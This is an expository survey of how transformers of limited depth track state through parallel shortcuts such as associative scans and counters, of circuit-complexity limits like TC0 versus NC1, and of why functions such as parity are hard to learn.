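# Parallel shortcuts in transformers of limited depth

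## Layers, steps and the two meanings of "shortcut"

The transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. The number of layers, called its depth, limits how many operations it can perform one after another before producing an answer. Many tasks, such as following a long series of chess moves or finding a route across a map, seem to need more steps than that. Transformers trained on such tasks often get them right anyway, so they cannot be carrying out one step per layer. To find out what the networks do instead, researchers have proved which quick methods are possible, trained small networks on artificial tasks and inspected the results, and tested large language models. They usually find either a parallel method, which handles many steps at once, or a collection of rules of thumb. Both often fail on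 inputs unlike the training data.

### How a transformer computes

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an artificial task, a token can be a single symbol such as "flip". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, which was built for machine translation and used vectors of 512 numbers. There is one vector for each position, and the rest of the network revises these vectors.

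Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, the network assigns weights to the positions it can draw on (in a language model, itself and the earlier ones) and takes a weighted sum of what they hold. The weights depend on content. Attention can copy from one position by putting almost all the weight on it, or average many positions by weighting them evenly. The second part, the feed-forward block, is a small network that works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the position's existing vector, and the next layer repeats the procedure with its own weights. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run from the input to a single output token.

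All positions go through a layer at the same time. A recurrent neural network, the older design, reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary:

h_t = g(h_{t−1}, u_t)

Here u_t is the vector for the new symbol, h_t is the summary after reading it, and g is the same function at every step, so reading 1,000 symbols means applying g 1,000 times in a row. Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence largely for speed. The number of operations a recurrent layer must do in sequence grows in proportion to the length of the input, while an attention layer needs only a constant number, so parallel hardware can train a transformer much faster.

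Limited depth becomes a problem when the input describes a long chain of changes. A network with 12 layers has only 12 chances to move information around, even if it has 144 attention heads (units that work side by side within the layers), as Arora (2022) points out in *Some intuitions about transformers*. If it handled one change per layer, it would get through only the first 12 changes in a sequence of 100. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) used similar proportions in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, where they trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols.

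*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) traces the difficulty to the direction of information flow. Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and forward along the sequence, never back down to lower layers. If the network computes the situation after step t from the situation after step t−1, the newer result must be in a higher layer than the older one, so the network eventually runs out of layers. Likewise, if the network settles the meaning of an ambiguous word only in layer 6, layers 1 to 5 cannot use that meaning when they process later words.

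A model that writes out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, gets around the limit because each token it writes is fed back into the first layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that without these steps, a model's depth bounds the number of serial computations it can perform, while T intermediate tokens raise the possible number to T.

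Some long tasks can be done without a long chain of dependent steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A solver can fill many blanks independently in an easy puzzle, but in a hard one each blank depends on others. A batch of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but only the easy ones go faster with more processors. The paper also concedes that a problem can be serial in general and still have a parallel method that covers most of the cases people meet in practice. This matters a lot here because training rewards a network for the cases in its data, not for the worst case.

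### Light switches and cups

Much of the research concerns state tracking. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) informally describe this as working out the state of the world after a series of updates given in a text. Following a story, a computer program or a chess game involves state tracking. For experiments and proofs, researchers prefer a simplified version in which the number of steps and the right answer are unambiguous.

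That version is the semiautomaton. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols, and a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the next symbol. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the rule is

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

where q is the state, σ the input symbol and δ the rule. The resemblance to the recurrent network is no accident. A recurrent network can run any semiautomaton by building δ into its update g and applying it once per symbol, provided that g is rich enough to express δ.

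A light switch is about the simplest interesting case. It has two states, on and off, and two inputs, "flip" and "leave alone". If the light is off at first, it is on after an odd number of flips and off after an even number. Mathematicians call this odd-or-even property parity, which is also the usual name for the task in the literature.

Three cups on a table are a harder case because the order of the inputs matters. The cups can stand in six orders, so there are six states, and each input is an instruction to rearrange them, such as "swap the left and middle cups". Starting from A, B, C, swapping left and middle and then middle and right gives B, C, A, while the same two swaps in the reverse order give C, A, B. An observer therefore can't work out where cup A is from any count of the swaps, although a count of the flips is enough for the light switch.

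S3 is the set of all rearrangements of three objects, and S5 is the set for five objects, with 120 members. Both are standard test cases. S5 is special because many other state-tracking tasks can be converted into tracking five or more objects, as Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*

Simulating a semiautomaton means outputting its state after every symbol, not only at the end. For a light that is initially off, the correct output for the sequence flip, leave, flip, flip is on, on, off, on. Formally, a network simulates the semiautomaton at a given length only if it does this correctly for every input sequence of that length. The definition covers only outputs, so a network can simulate the switch perfectly without ever storing "the light is now on" internally and updating it.

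### A quick method and a lucky rule

"Shortcut" has two senses in this literature, and they are easy to run together because one network can be an example of both.

In the computational sense, which comes from Liu and colleagues, a shortcut is a correct solution whose depth grows more slowly than T, the number of steps. Strictly, the term applies to a series of networks, one for each value of T. Networks that always needed half as many layers as steps would not qualify, since doubling the steps would double the layers. Liu and colleagues also want the networks to stay reasonably narrow, because a very wide network of constant depth could store a table of answers to every possible sequence. For sequences of 100 light-switch settings, that table would need about 10^30 entries.

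A shortcut in this sense need not make any errors. For the light switch, an attention head that spreads its weight evenly can supply the number of flips so far, and the feed-forward block can then turn the count into odd or even. One layer gives the right answer at any length, if the feed-forward block is wide enough to handle every count that can arise. Counting doesn't work for the cups, but the instructions can be combined in pairs. Any two successive rearrangements amount to a single rearrangement, so 100 instructions reduce to 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1. This takes seven rounds, which fit within 12 layers. The pairing procedure is called an associative scan, and Liu and colleagues proved that a construction of this kind exists for every semiautomaton.

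The statistical sense is older and more negative. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for rules that do well on test data resembling the training data and fail on data that differ from it. In one demonstration, they trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but did no better than chance when the objects appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location rather than shape. Testing only on pictures arranged as in training could not have exposed this, since both rules give the same answers on them. Only an out-of-distribution test, which uses data drawn from a different distribution than the training data, can tell the two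 rules apart. For sequences, the usual test of this kind is length generalization, which measures whether the network stays correct on inputs longer than any in training.

The two senses are independent. A network that relies on location saves no steps, and the pairing method for the cups has no hidden flaw. But both can occur in one network. Suppose a network learns to track the light switch by counting flips, training on sequences of 100 symbols, each chosen by a fair coin toss. Only about one such sequence in 25,000 contains 70 or more flips, so the network gets little practice at deciding whether a count like 83 is odd or even. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is how a partly learned computational shortcut becomes a statistical one. Counting is a sound method, but the network has not learned to tell odd from even for counts it rarely saw. A recurrent solution does not have this gap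 because it never forms the count.

### Rules of thumb, search, and how to look inside

A network can also do well without an overall method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that language models answer a problem such as 226 − 68 using many narrow rules. One neuron, for example, activates when the result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Together, enough of these small increases give 158 the highest score. The paper calls this a bag of heuristics, and "bundle of heuristics" means the same thing here.

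The other extreme is explicit search, in which a system generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and chooses among them. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) stress in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that whether a system searches depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. Similarly, a network that plays good moves or finds short routes may be searching, or it may be applying rules that happen to pick out good ones, and it is often impossible to tell which from its outputs alone.

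To look inside a network, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads some quantity, such as the current order of the cups, from the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) counts this among the method's main limitations. A powerful probe may also have memorized patterns in its own training data, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the network.

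Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries landmark information that the model uses. Putting activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a normal run tests whether the originals are necessary. The two tests can disagree, for instance when either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, so disabling one changes nothing.

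Patching also has limits. Most experiments change one component at a time, and Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that such experiments generally cannot establish whether one component's effect would stay the same if another changed. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. When they tested one well-known connection in the small language model GPT-2, the effect shifted by a median of only 2.62 percent of its typical size. A more ordinary problem is that different algorithms can leave similar traces. Li and colleagues, who used both probes and patching on networks that track permutations, treat a match with an algorithm's expected pattern as necessary but not sufficient evidence for that algorithm.

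### The questions

The first question is which shallow solutions exist, and it has to be answered by proof. Which of them training finds is a separate question, because a network may be able to represent a solution that training never reaches. Finding out when the learned solutions break requires tests on longer or otherwise unfamiliar inputs. The hardest question is what the results show about the pressures of training. Networks might learn fast parallel methods because training has something like a speed prior, a built-in preference for programs that are short and finish quickly, or only because a network with 12 layers cannot take 100 steps in a row.

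## Proofs that a few layers can replace many steps

Liu and colleagues proved that the pairing method can simulate T steps of any semiautomaton with about log T layers. For a large class of semiautomata, they also found constructions whose depth does not grow with T. The proofs specify the weights without any training, and every construction saves layers by using more of another resource.

### Why depth alone is not enough

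Formally, Liu and colleagues require a shortcut's depth to be o(T), meaning that depth divided by T approaches zero as T grows. Depths of √T and log T both qualify.

A network can meet this definition trivially by looking up answers in a table of every possible sequence, or in smaller tables spread across layers. For example, each of √T layers could look up the result of √T consecutive steps. For a light switch and 10,000 steps, that takes 100 layers, each with a table for all 2^100 combinations of 100 inputs. To exclude such cases, Liu and colleagues require that width grow at most polynomially in T, the number of states |Q| and the number of input symbols.

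This is a condition on growth, so it rules out little at any one length. With 100 steps, the same cheat takes ten layers and tables for only 1,024 combinations of inputs, which is a plausible size for a real network.

### Combining instructions in pairs

The general construction stores functions, whereas a step-by-step simulation stores the current state and updates it. Each input symbol defines a function that maps every state to the next state, which a network can represent as a list of |Q| entries. Composing two of these functions gives another function of the same kind. The functions must stay in order, but they can be grouped in any way. For example, combining steps 1 and 2 and then adding step 3 gives the same result as combining steps 2 and 3 first and then putting step 1 before them.

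Three cups start in the order ABC. L swaps the left and middle cups, and R swaps the middle and right cups. Carrying out the eight instructions L, R, L, R, L, L, R, L one at a time gives the orders BAC, BCA, CBA, CAB, ACB, CAB, CBA and finally BCA.

L and R can be combined in pairs. L followed by R, which we call a left turn, moves the leftmost cup to the right-hand end and changes ABC into BCA. R followed by L is a right turn, which changes ABC into CAB. L followed by L does nothing. Three turns in the same direction bring every cup back to its place, so two turns in one direction equal one turn in the other.

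| | Functions still to combine |
|---|---|
| Instructions | L, R, L, R, L, L, R, L |
| After round 1 | left turn, left turn, no change, right turn |
| After round 2 | right turn, right turn |
| After round 3 | left turn |

The remaining left turn takes ABC to BCA, the same order the slow method gives. The last four swaps could be processed without knowing the order of the cups after the first four.

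Simulation requires the order after every swap, not only the last, so the transformer runs the procedure at all positions at once. In layer 1, each position combines its own instruction with the one before it. In layer 2, it combines that result with the one from two positions back, and in layer 3, it combines the new result with the one from four positions back. Position 8 then covers steps 1 to 8, position 7 covers steps 1 to 7, and so on down to position 1. Where a position would need to read from before the start of the sequence, it reads padding instead. This is the associative scan, which Hillis and Steele described for parallel computers in 1986.

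Two attention heads per layer fetch the functions, one from the position itself and one from the earlier position. The feed-forward block composes them by looking up each state in the earlier function and then looking up the result in the later one. Because it works state by state, the block takes about 150 hidden units for the six orders of the cups, whereas a table of every possible pair of functions would have over two billion entries.

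Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate T steps of any semiautomaton with |Q| states using log₂ T layers (rounded up), vectors of 2|Q| + 2 numbers and a feed-forward width of order |Q|². For a million steps, 20 layers are enough.

The argument requires only that steps combine associatively, so the set of states need not be finite. In *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers*, Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues (2024) apply it to weighted automata, whose state is a vector of n real numbers that each input symbol multiplies by a matrix. This class includes hidden Markov models, a standard statistical tool for sequences. The depth is again of order log T. Exact simulation requires a special layer that can multiply its inputs. With ordinary feed-forward blocks, the simulation is approximate and the width rises from order n² to order n⁴, but reducing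 the error does not require a larger network. Rizvi and colleagues also extend the result to inputs that are balanced trees.

The original construction's weights depend on T, so 128 steps and 256 steps require different networks. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) also object that it drops residual connections (the additions that carry each vector forward from layer to layer) and relies on unusual position codes. They prove that a transformer without these problems can compute whether a semiautomaton ends in a given set of states, using one fixed set of weights for inputs of any length. It repeats a block of eight layers about log T times, then applies nine final layers. The main new component is a seven-layer routine for division with remainder, which the network uses to route information between positions.

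Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that 32 layers are enough for inputs of length 107, and 80 layers for about 440,000. These figures imply four layers for each doubling of the length, but the repeated block in their theorem has eight, so the exact length that a given depth can handle depends on how few layers the construction can use per doubling. Either way, that length grows exponentially with depth.

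### Counting in a single layer

The one-layer counting method for the light switch needs an adjustment because attention computes averages, and equal weights cannot distinguish one flip in two symbols from 50 flips in 100. Liu and colleagues add a dummy token at the front that absorbs part of the attention. Its share falls along the sequence so that each real symbol has a weight of 1/(2T) at every position. The head then outputs the number of flips divided by 2T, and the feed-forward block can recover the count from that.

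To turn the count into odd or even, a block made of standard units has to store the answer for each count separately. For a counter that starts again after n steps, the proof uses a width of 4nT, where T is the total number of steps. A light switch has n = 2, so the width for 100 steps is 800 units. If the units could compute a sine wave, a few would be enough for any number of steps, because a sine wave repeats regularly, as odd and even do.

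One layer can run several independent counters in parallel, so it is enough whenever the inputs are reversible and their order doesn't matter.

### Counters, memories and "solvable" semiautomata

The order of the instructions does matter when a car on a circular track can either drive one place forward or make a U-turn. In *Thinking Fast with Transformers*, a talk about the paper, Liu, Ash and colleagues use a track with places 0 to 3 and the instructions drive, drive, drive, turn, drive, drive, turn, turn, drive.

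The car's direction depends only on whether the number of U-turns so far is odd or even, so a network can work it out at every position in the sequence by counting. Each "drive" then becomes +1 or −1 depending on the current direction, which here gives +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1. A second count adds these up and takes the remainder after division by 4. The sum is 0, so the car is back where it started, facing the other way. This method needs no more layers for nine million instructions than for nine.

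The three cups work in the same way. The orders ABC, BCA and CAB are rotations of one another, the other three are rotations of CBA, and every swap moves the cups from one set to the other. A network can't track the cups with a single count, but it can with two in succession. It first counts the swaps to determine which set the order is in, then adds up the rotations with the appropriate signs. Liu and colleagues' general method for joining two counters this way uses four layers, while the pairing method uses seven for 100 swaps.

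A group is "solvable" if it can be split this way, stage by stage, until only counters remain. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) gives the example of S3, the group of the three cups, which splits into a counter that repeats after three steps and one that repeats after two. This process fails for S5, the group of rearrangements of five objects. Counting swaps still divides the 120 rearrangements into two sets of 60, but the 60 that take an even number of swaps form a group in which order matters and no part can be tracked before the rest. S5 is therefore not solvable, and a fixed-depth solution for it would overturn a widely held conjecture in complexity theory.

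Swaps and U-turns can be undone, but many inputs destroy information. An "off" button leaves the light off whatever its state was before. *Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata* (2011) defines a reset as an input that sends every state to the same state. To handle resets, Liu and colleagues use a memory unit that keeps the last value written to it. One attention head can simulate this unit by scoring every write above every non-write and later writes above earlier ones, so that nearly all the attention goes to the latest write.

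In 1965, Krohn and Rhodes proved that these parts are enough to build every finite semiautomaton. *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata* (2020) explains that the parts are resettable memories and simple groups, which are groups that do not break down any further. They form a cascade, in which each part receives only the original input and the states of the parts before it. A transformer's layers suit this arrangement because later layers can use what earlier layers have computed. A semiautomaton is solvable if all the groups in its cascade are solvable, and it then consists entirely of counters and memories. Each counter or memory takes one layer plus a fixed amount of wiring, and the number of levels in the cascade depends on |Q|, not on T.

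The general guarantee is far from practical. Depth is of order |Q|² log |Q|, attention width is exponential in |Q|, and feed-forward width is doubly exponential, with a further term proportional to T for the counters. For six states, the explicit bounds in the proof give about 320 layers and more than 10^50 hidden units. The pairing method would need 320 layers only for a sequence of about 2^320 steps. The theorem's bounds are for the worst case, and a particular case can need far less, as the cups example shows. But the theorem shows that a large T does not by itself require a deep network.

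The memory unit may also be the wrong building block. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) warns that transformers may not be able to implement it, and instead uses a finer decomposition, published by Stiffler in 1973, whose pieces match different types of attention head. This need not conflict with the result of Liu and colleagues, who build their memory unit separately for each length and let the attention weights grow with T.

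### Finding the last wall

For some semiautomata there are much better solutions than the Krohn-Rhodes theorem provides. Liu and colleagues study a walker in a corridor with a wall at each end, where a step into a wall has no effect. Without walls, the network could simply add up the steps. With them, the sum goes wrong at the first collision. Here is a corridor with squares 0 to 3 and a walker who starts on square 0:

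| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | right | right | left | right | right | right | left | left |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Actual square | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The walker hits the right-hand wall on the sixth move, so from then on the total is one too high. But given that the walker was last at a wall after step 6, on square 3, the network only has to add the two later moves to get square 1.

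The running totals are enough to find that moment. We go back from the end until the totals have taken four different values, as many as there are squares. In the example, this stretch begins at step 3 with its lowest total, 1, and reaches its highest, 4, at step 6. Whichever extreme comes later marks the last contact with a wall, the right-hand wall if it is the highest total and the left-hand wall if it is the lowest. Here the total rises by three between steps 3 and 6, which is the full length of the corridor, so the walker must end up at the right-hand wall, either by walking the whole way or by running into the wall along the way.

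In the transformer, the first attention layer computes the running totals. The second has one head for each possible difference from the current total, from −3 to +3 here, and each head finds the most recent position whose total differs by that amount. The feed-forward block compares these positions, identifies the wall and computes the square. Two attention layers are enough, however long the corridor and the walk are. The number of heads grows with the number of squares, and the feed-forward width grows with T.

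The figure of two layers slightly understates what the construction needs. To choose the right stretch, the last feed-forward block has to compute the smallest of several numbers, which ordinary units are bad at. Unless the block contains a special operation that outputs a maximum or minimum directly, either its internal depth must grow with the logarithm of the number of squares or its width must grow exponentially. The saving is still large, since corridors are among the worst cases for a standard form of the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition. Liu and colleagues leave open which other tasks allow similar savings.

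### What the saved layers cost

| Method | Works for | Depth | What grows instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables for blocks of √T steps | all semiautomata | √T | width, exponentially in √T |
| Combining in pairs | all semiautomata | log₂ T | attention weights, slightly faster than T |
| Counting | counters | 1 | feed-forward width, in proportion to T |
| Counters and memories | solvable semiautomata | fixed by \|Q\| | width, in proportion to T and at least exponentially in \|Q\| |
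| Finding the last wall | corridors | 2 | feed-forward width, in proportion to T, and the number of heads |

The total work also increases. For 100 swaps of the cups, a step-by-step simulation does 100 look-ups. The pairing method runs seven rounds at 100 positions and looks up all six orders each time, for a total of 4,200 look-ups. It finishes sooner only because hardware can do most of them at the same time.

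Shortcuts can also require high numerical precision. Liu and colleagues represent each position as a point on a circle, using two coordinates. As T grows, neighbouring points crowd together, and the attention weights have to grow roughly as T log T to distinguish them. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the same pairing scheme but represents positions with vectors whose number of coordinates grows as log T, so a little extra width replaces the extra precision.

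Width can also replace depth on tasks other than simulating semiautomata. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth can solve several graph problems if its width grows in proportion to input size.

Adding blank tokens, called padding, after the input gives a transformer more positions at which to compute, and so more working space without wider vectors. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) treats padding as a way to add width and looping, the repeated use of the same layers, as a way to add depth. The two are not interchangeable, and *Looped Transformers* (2026) stresses that at fixed depth, even a polynomial amount of padding does not take a transformer beyond what constant-depth circuits can do.

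*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer with both padding and looping can decide whether a string of N symbols fits a given context-free grammar in about log N loops. Context-free grammars allow unlimited nesting of the kind found in brackets and computer code. No semiautomaton can keep track of unlimited nesting, because it has only finitely many states.

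It does so by considering possible phrases in parallel, including phrases with a gap for another phrase to fill. Splitting the parse tree into pieces of roughly equal size keeps the number of rounds logarithmic, even for a lopsided tree. Because the right places to split aren't known in advance, it has to try every possibility. A phrase with a gap has four endpoints, so there are about N⁴ candidates, each with about N² possible splits. The construction therefore uses on the order of N⁶ padding symbols, or 10^12 for a string of 100 symbols, ignoring constant factors. For grammars that give each string at most one parse, Jerad and colleagues reduce this to N³, or a million for the same string, but the number of loops rises from order log N to order (log N)².

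## Proofs of what fixed depth cannot do, and of what is hard to learn

The fixed-depth constructions cover only solvable semiautomata, which leaves out S5. Circuit complexity, the study of how large and deep a circuit must be to solve a problem, gives a strong reason to think that no fixed depth is enough for S5. Other results concern tasks that a transformer can solve in principle but has difficulty learning.

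### Transformers as circuits

A circuit here is a network of gates that each output 0 or 1. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length.

The circuit classes TC0 and NC1 both limit the number of gates to a polynomial in the input length. In TC0, the depth stays the same however long the input is, but a threshold gate can take any number of inputs and output whether at least k of them (or at most k) are 1. In NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

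The light switch problem is in TC0. For four inputs, one row of gates tests whether there are at least one, two, three or four flips. The number of flips is odd if there is at least one but not at least two, or at least three but not four. Longer inputs need more gates but no more rows.

NC1 contains everything in TC0, because circuits of gates with few inputs can compute a threshold function in logarithmic depth. It is not known whether NC1 contains anything more.

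Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits for an input of n tokens. That is enough to identify any position (20 bits cover a million tokens), but not to pack a long input into one vector. Under this assumption, an attention head takes a weighted average of short numbers. Threshold circuits can do the sums and the division in constant depth, so a circuit of fixed depth can compute a fixed number of layers. Chiang (2024) extended the limit in *Transformers in Uniform TC0* to far higher precision than practical computers use. The proof does not cover chain of thought, because the network then reads its own output.

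Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train, and speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. They also suggest that the limit may help learning by narrowing the range of solutions, though they had no evidence of this.

### Why five cups are hard

In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. His proof converts logic gates into sequences of these rearrangements.

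Suppose five cups stand in places 1 to 5. Move X shifts each cup one place to the right, except the cup in place 5, which goes to place 1. Move Y sends the cup in place 1 to place 3, the one in 3 to 5, the one in 5 to 4, the one in 4 to 2, and the one in 2 to 1.

| Move | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| X | E A B C D |
| Y | A C E D B |
| Undo X | C E D B A |
| Undo Y | D C A E B |

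If we leave out X and "undo X", or Y and "undo Y", the two remaining moves cancel and the cups end where they started. Suppose we make the X moves only if one input bit is 1, and the Y moves only if another is 1. Then the order of the cups changes only when both bits are 1, so the four moves compute AND.

Together they also take the cups round a single loop of all five places, as X and Y do, so with the places relabelled, the whole block can replace X or Y in a larger AND. To get NOT, we add the reverse of the block's overall effect at the end, so that the block now changes the order exactly when it previously did not. AND and NOT are enough to build any circuit. Each level of gates multiplies the number of moves by four, so a circuit of depth 10 becomes about a million moves. When depth is logarithmic in the input length, the number of moves is only polynomial. A method for tracking five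 cups can thus evaluate every circuit in NC1.

With three cups, the trick soon fails. Swapping left and middle, then middle and right, and undoing both in the same order leaves a turn. But two turns give the same result in either order, so an AND built from them does nothing. In every solvable group, nesting the trick fails in this way after a fixed number of levels.

So if a fixed-depth transformer could track five cups at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. More generally, Liu and colleagues state that unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with fixed depth, width polynomial in T and precision of order log T bits can simulate any non-solvable semiautomaton once T is large enough.

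They give 60 as the smallest number of states for which this applies, but five are enough by their own definition of a semiautomaton. The state can be the place of a single cup, with X and Y as inputs. In the example, the final place of cup A is enough to determine the answer, because the cup ends in place 3 if both bits are 1 and in place 1 otherwise. Four states are too few, because every group of rearrangements of four objects is solvable.

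### Is the limit proved?

The limit depends on a conjecture that was still open in November 2026, when *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) relied on it. A proof does not look close. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. A proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, also appeared in November 2026, but Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

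Widely used conjectures can turn out to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, on which many hardness results depended. That hypothesis concerned a very different kind of problem, so its refutation is little evidence about TC0. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, fixed-depth circuits for S5 would exist, but a transformer might still be unable to implement them.

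For weaker models of a transformer, some limits can be proved without relying on a conjecture. The class AC0 is like TC0 but has only AND, OR and NOT gates, and complexity theorists proved in the 1980s that it does not contain parity. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) cites a proof that transformers stay within AC0 if their numerical precision is the same at all input lengths. This may seem the more realistic case, since real networks use 16 or 32 bits. Such a network cannot track a light switch at every length. It cannot track five cups either, because swapping the same two cups back and forth is equivalent to flipping a light switch. S5 is therefore no longer special in this model, since the network cannot implement even the simplest counter at every length.

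*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) adds an intermediate level of precision, at which transformers can track only some of the semiautomata that contain no counters. With more precision, transformers may be able to track more semiautomata, but only solvable ones, and it is unknown whether they can track all the solvable ones. Liu and colleagues' fixed-depth constructions probably do not settle this question because their networks become wider as T grows.

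### What logarithmic depth adds

If depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can track five cups by the pairing method. Merrill and Sabharwal's later paper on log-depth transformers shows that they can also solve graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another. Connectivity is probably outside TC0 too, and the assumption behind this is safer than the one for S5, because if NC1 contains problems outside TC0, so does the larger class in which connectivity is among the hardest problems.

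Each round of the method doubles the maximum length of the paths the network has found. At first, the network represents only the direct links between points. In each round, it checks every pair of points i and j for a point k such that it has already found a path from i to k and one from k to j. After one round it has found all paths of up to two links, after two rounds up to four, and after three up to eight. A round takes two layers, and 18 more layers prepare the input and read off the answer.

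For 128 points, seven rounds are enough, for a total of 32 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers could handle 2.1 billion points and call such limits "practically unbounded". These limits account only for depth. The construction also needs a blank token for every combination of i, j and k, or about two million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion.

Their estimates for semiautomata are also slightly too high. The shallower of their two constructions needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for an input of n symbols, so it is guaranteed to handle up to 64 symbols with 32 layers and about 262,000 with 80.

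Extra width and short chains of thought are poor substitutes for extra depth. A fixed-depth transformer remains in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length n, or if it writes a number of chain-of-thought tokens proportional to log n. Even logarithmic depth is not enough for problems such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, unless a further conjecture fails.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), as summarized by Altabaa and colleagues, compare a transformer to a group of computers that each hold a small part of the input and exchange messages in rounds. A transformer with depth of order R can simulate an algorithm with R rounds, and an algorithm with order L rounds can simulate a transformer with L layers. A lower bound on rounds therefore gives a lower bound on depth. Graph connectivity is conjectured to need more than a fixed number of rounds.

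Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky also study multi-hop lookup. One hop goes from a symbol to the symbol just after its most recent earlier occurrence. In the sequence B, C, A, B, D, A, one hop from the final A leads to the second B, and another leads to C. Doubling works here as well. Once every position stores where one hop leads, each can look up the result stored at that destination to find where two hops lead, and then four. So k hops take about log₂ k rounds.

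This comparison does not explain why S5 is hard. Given 10,000 moves of the cups, 100 computers could each combine 100 moves into one, and a single computer could then combine the 100 results. Two rounds are enough at any length if the number of computers and the number of moves each one combines grow together. The parallel-computing model allows this because it places no limit on what a computer does between messages, whereas a transformer's feed-forward block would have to combine all those moves within one layer.

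### Functions that depend on every input

Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error, or loss. A solution is easier to find if nearby weights also do fairly well. Hahn and Rofin (2024) identify functions whose solutions lack such surroundings. They use average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs x of n bits:

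as_n(f) = E_x [ number of positions i where f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) ]

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the average sensitivity of parity on 100 bits is 100. For majority (whether most bits are 1), a flip can change the answer only when the count is close to a tie, so the average sensitivity on 100 bits is about 8. A function that depends on only k fixed positions has an average sensitivity of at most k.

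Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function, it is also sensitive to changes in its weights, so its correct solutions are sharp, isolated minima of the loss. In the counting method for the light switch, for example, the attention head outputs the number of flips divided by 200 when there are 100 symbols. Neighbouring counts differ by only 0.005 in the output but have opposite answers, so a small change in the weights that shifts the output by 0.005 makes every answer wrong. In a network that computes majority, the same shift would change the answer for only about 8 percent of random inputs, those right at the boundary.

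The theory therefore predicts that parity is hard to learn and gets harder as inputs get longer. Altabaa and colleagues found that it was hard even for short inputs. They trained four-layer transformers on 65,536 examples of eight bits each, and accuracy on the training examples ranged from 49.7 to 59.1 percent across five runs. A network of that size could easily have stored the answers for all 256 eight-bit strings, so the failure must lie in training rather than in what the network can express.

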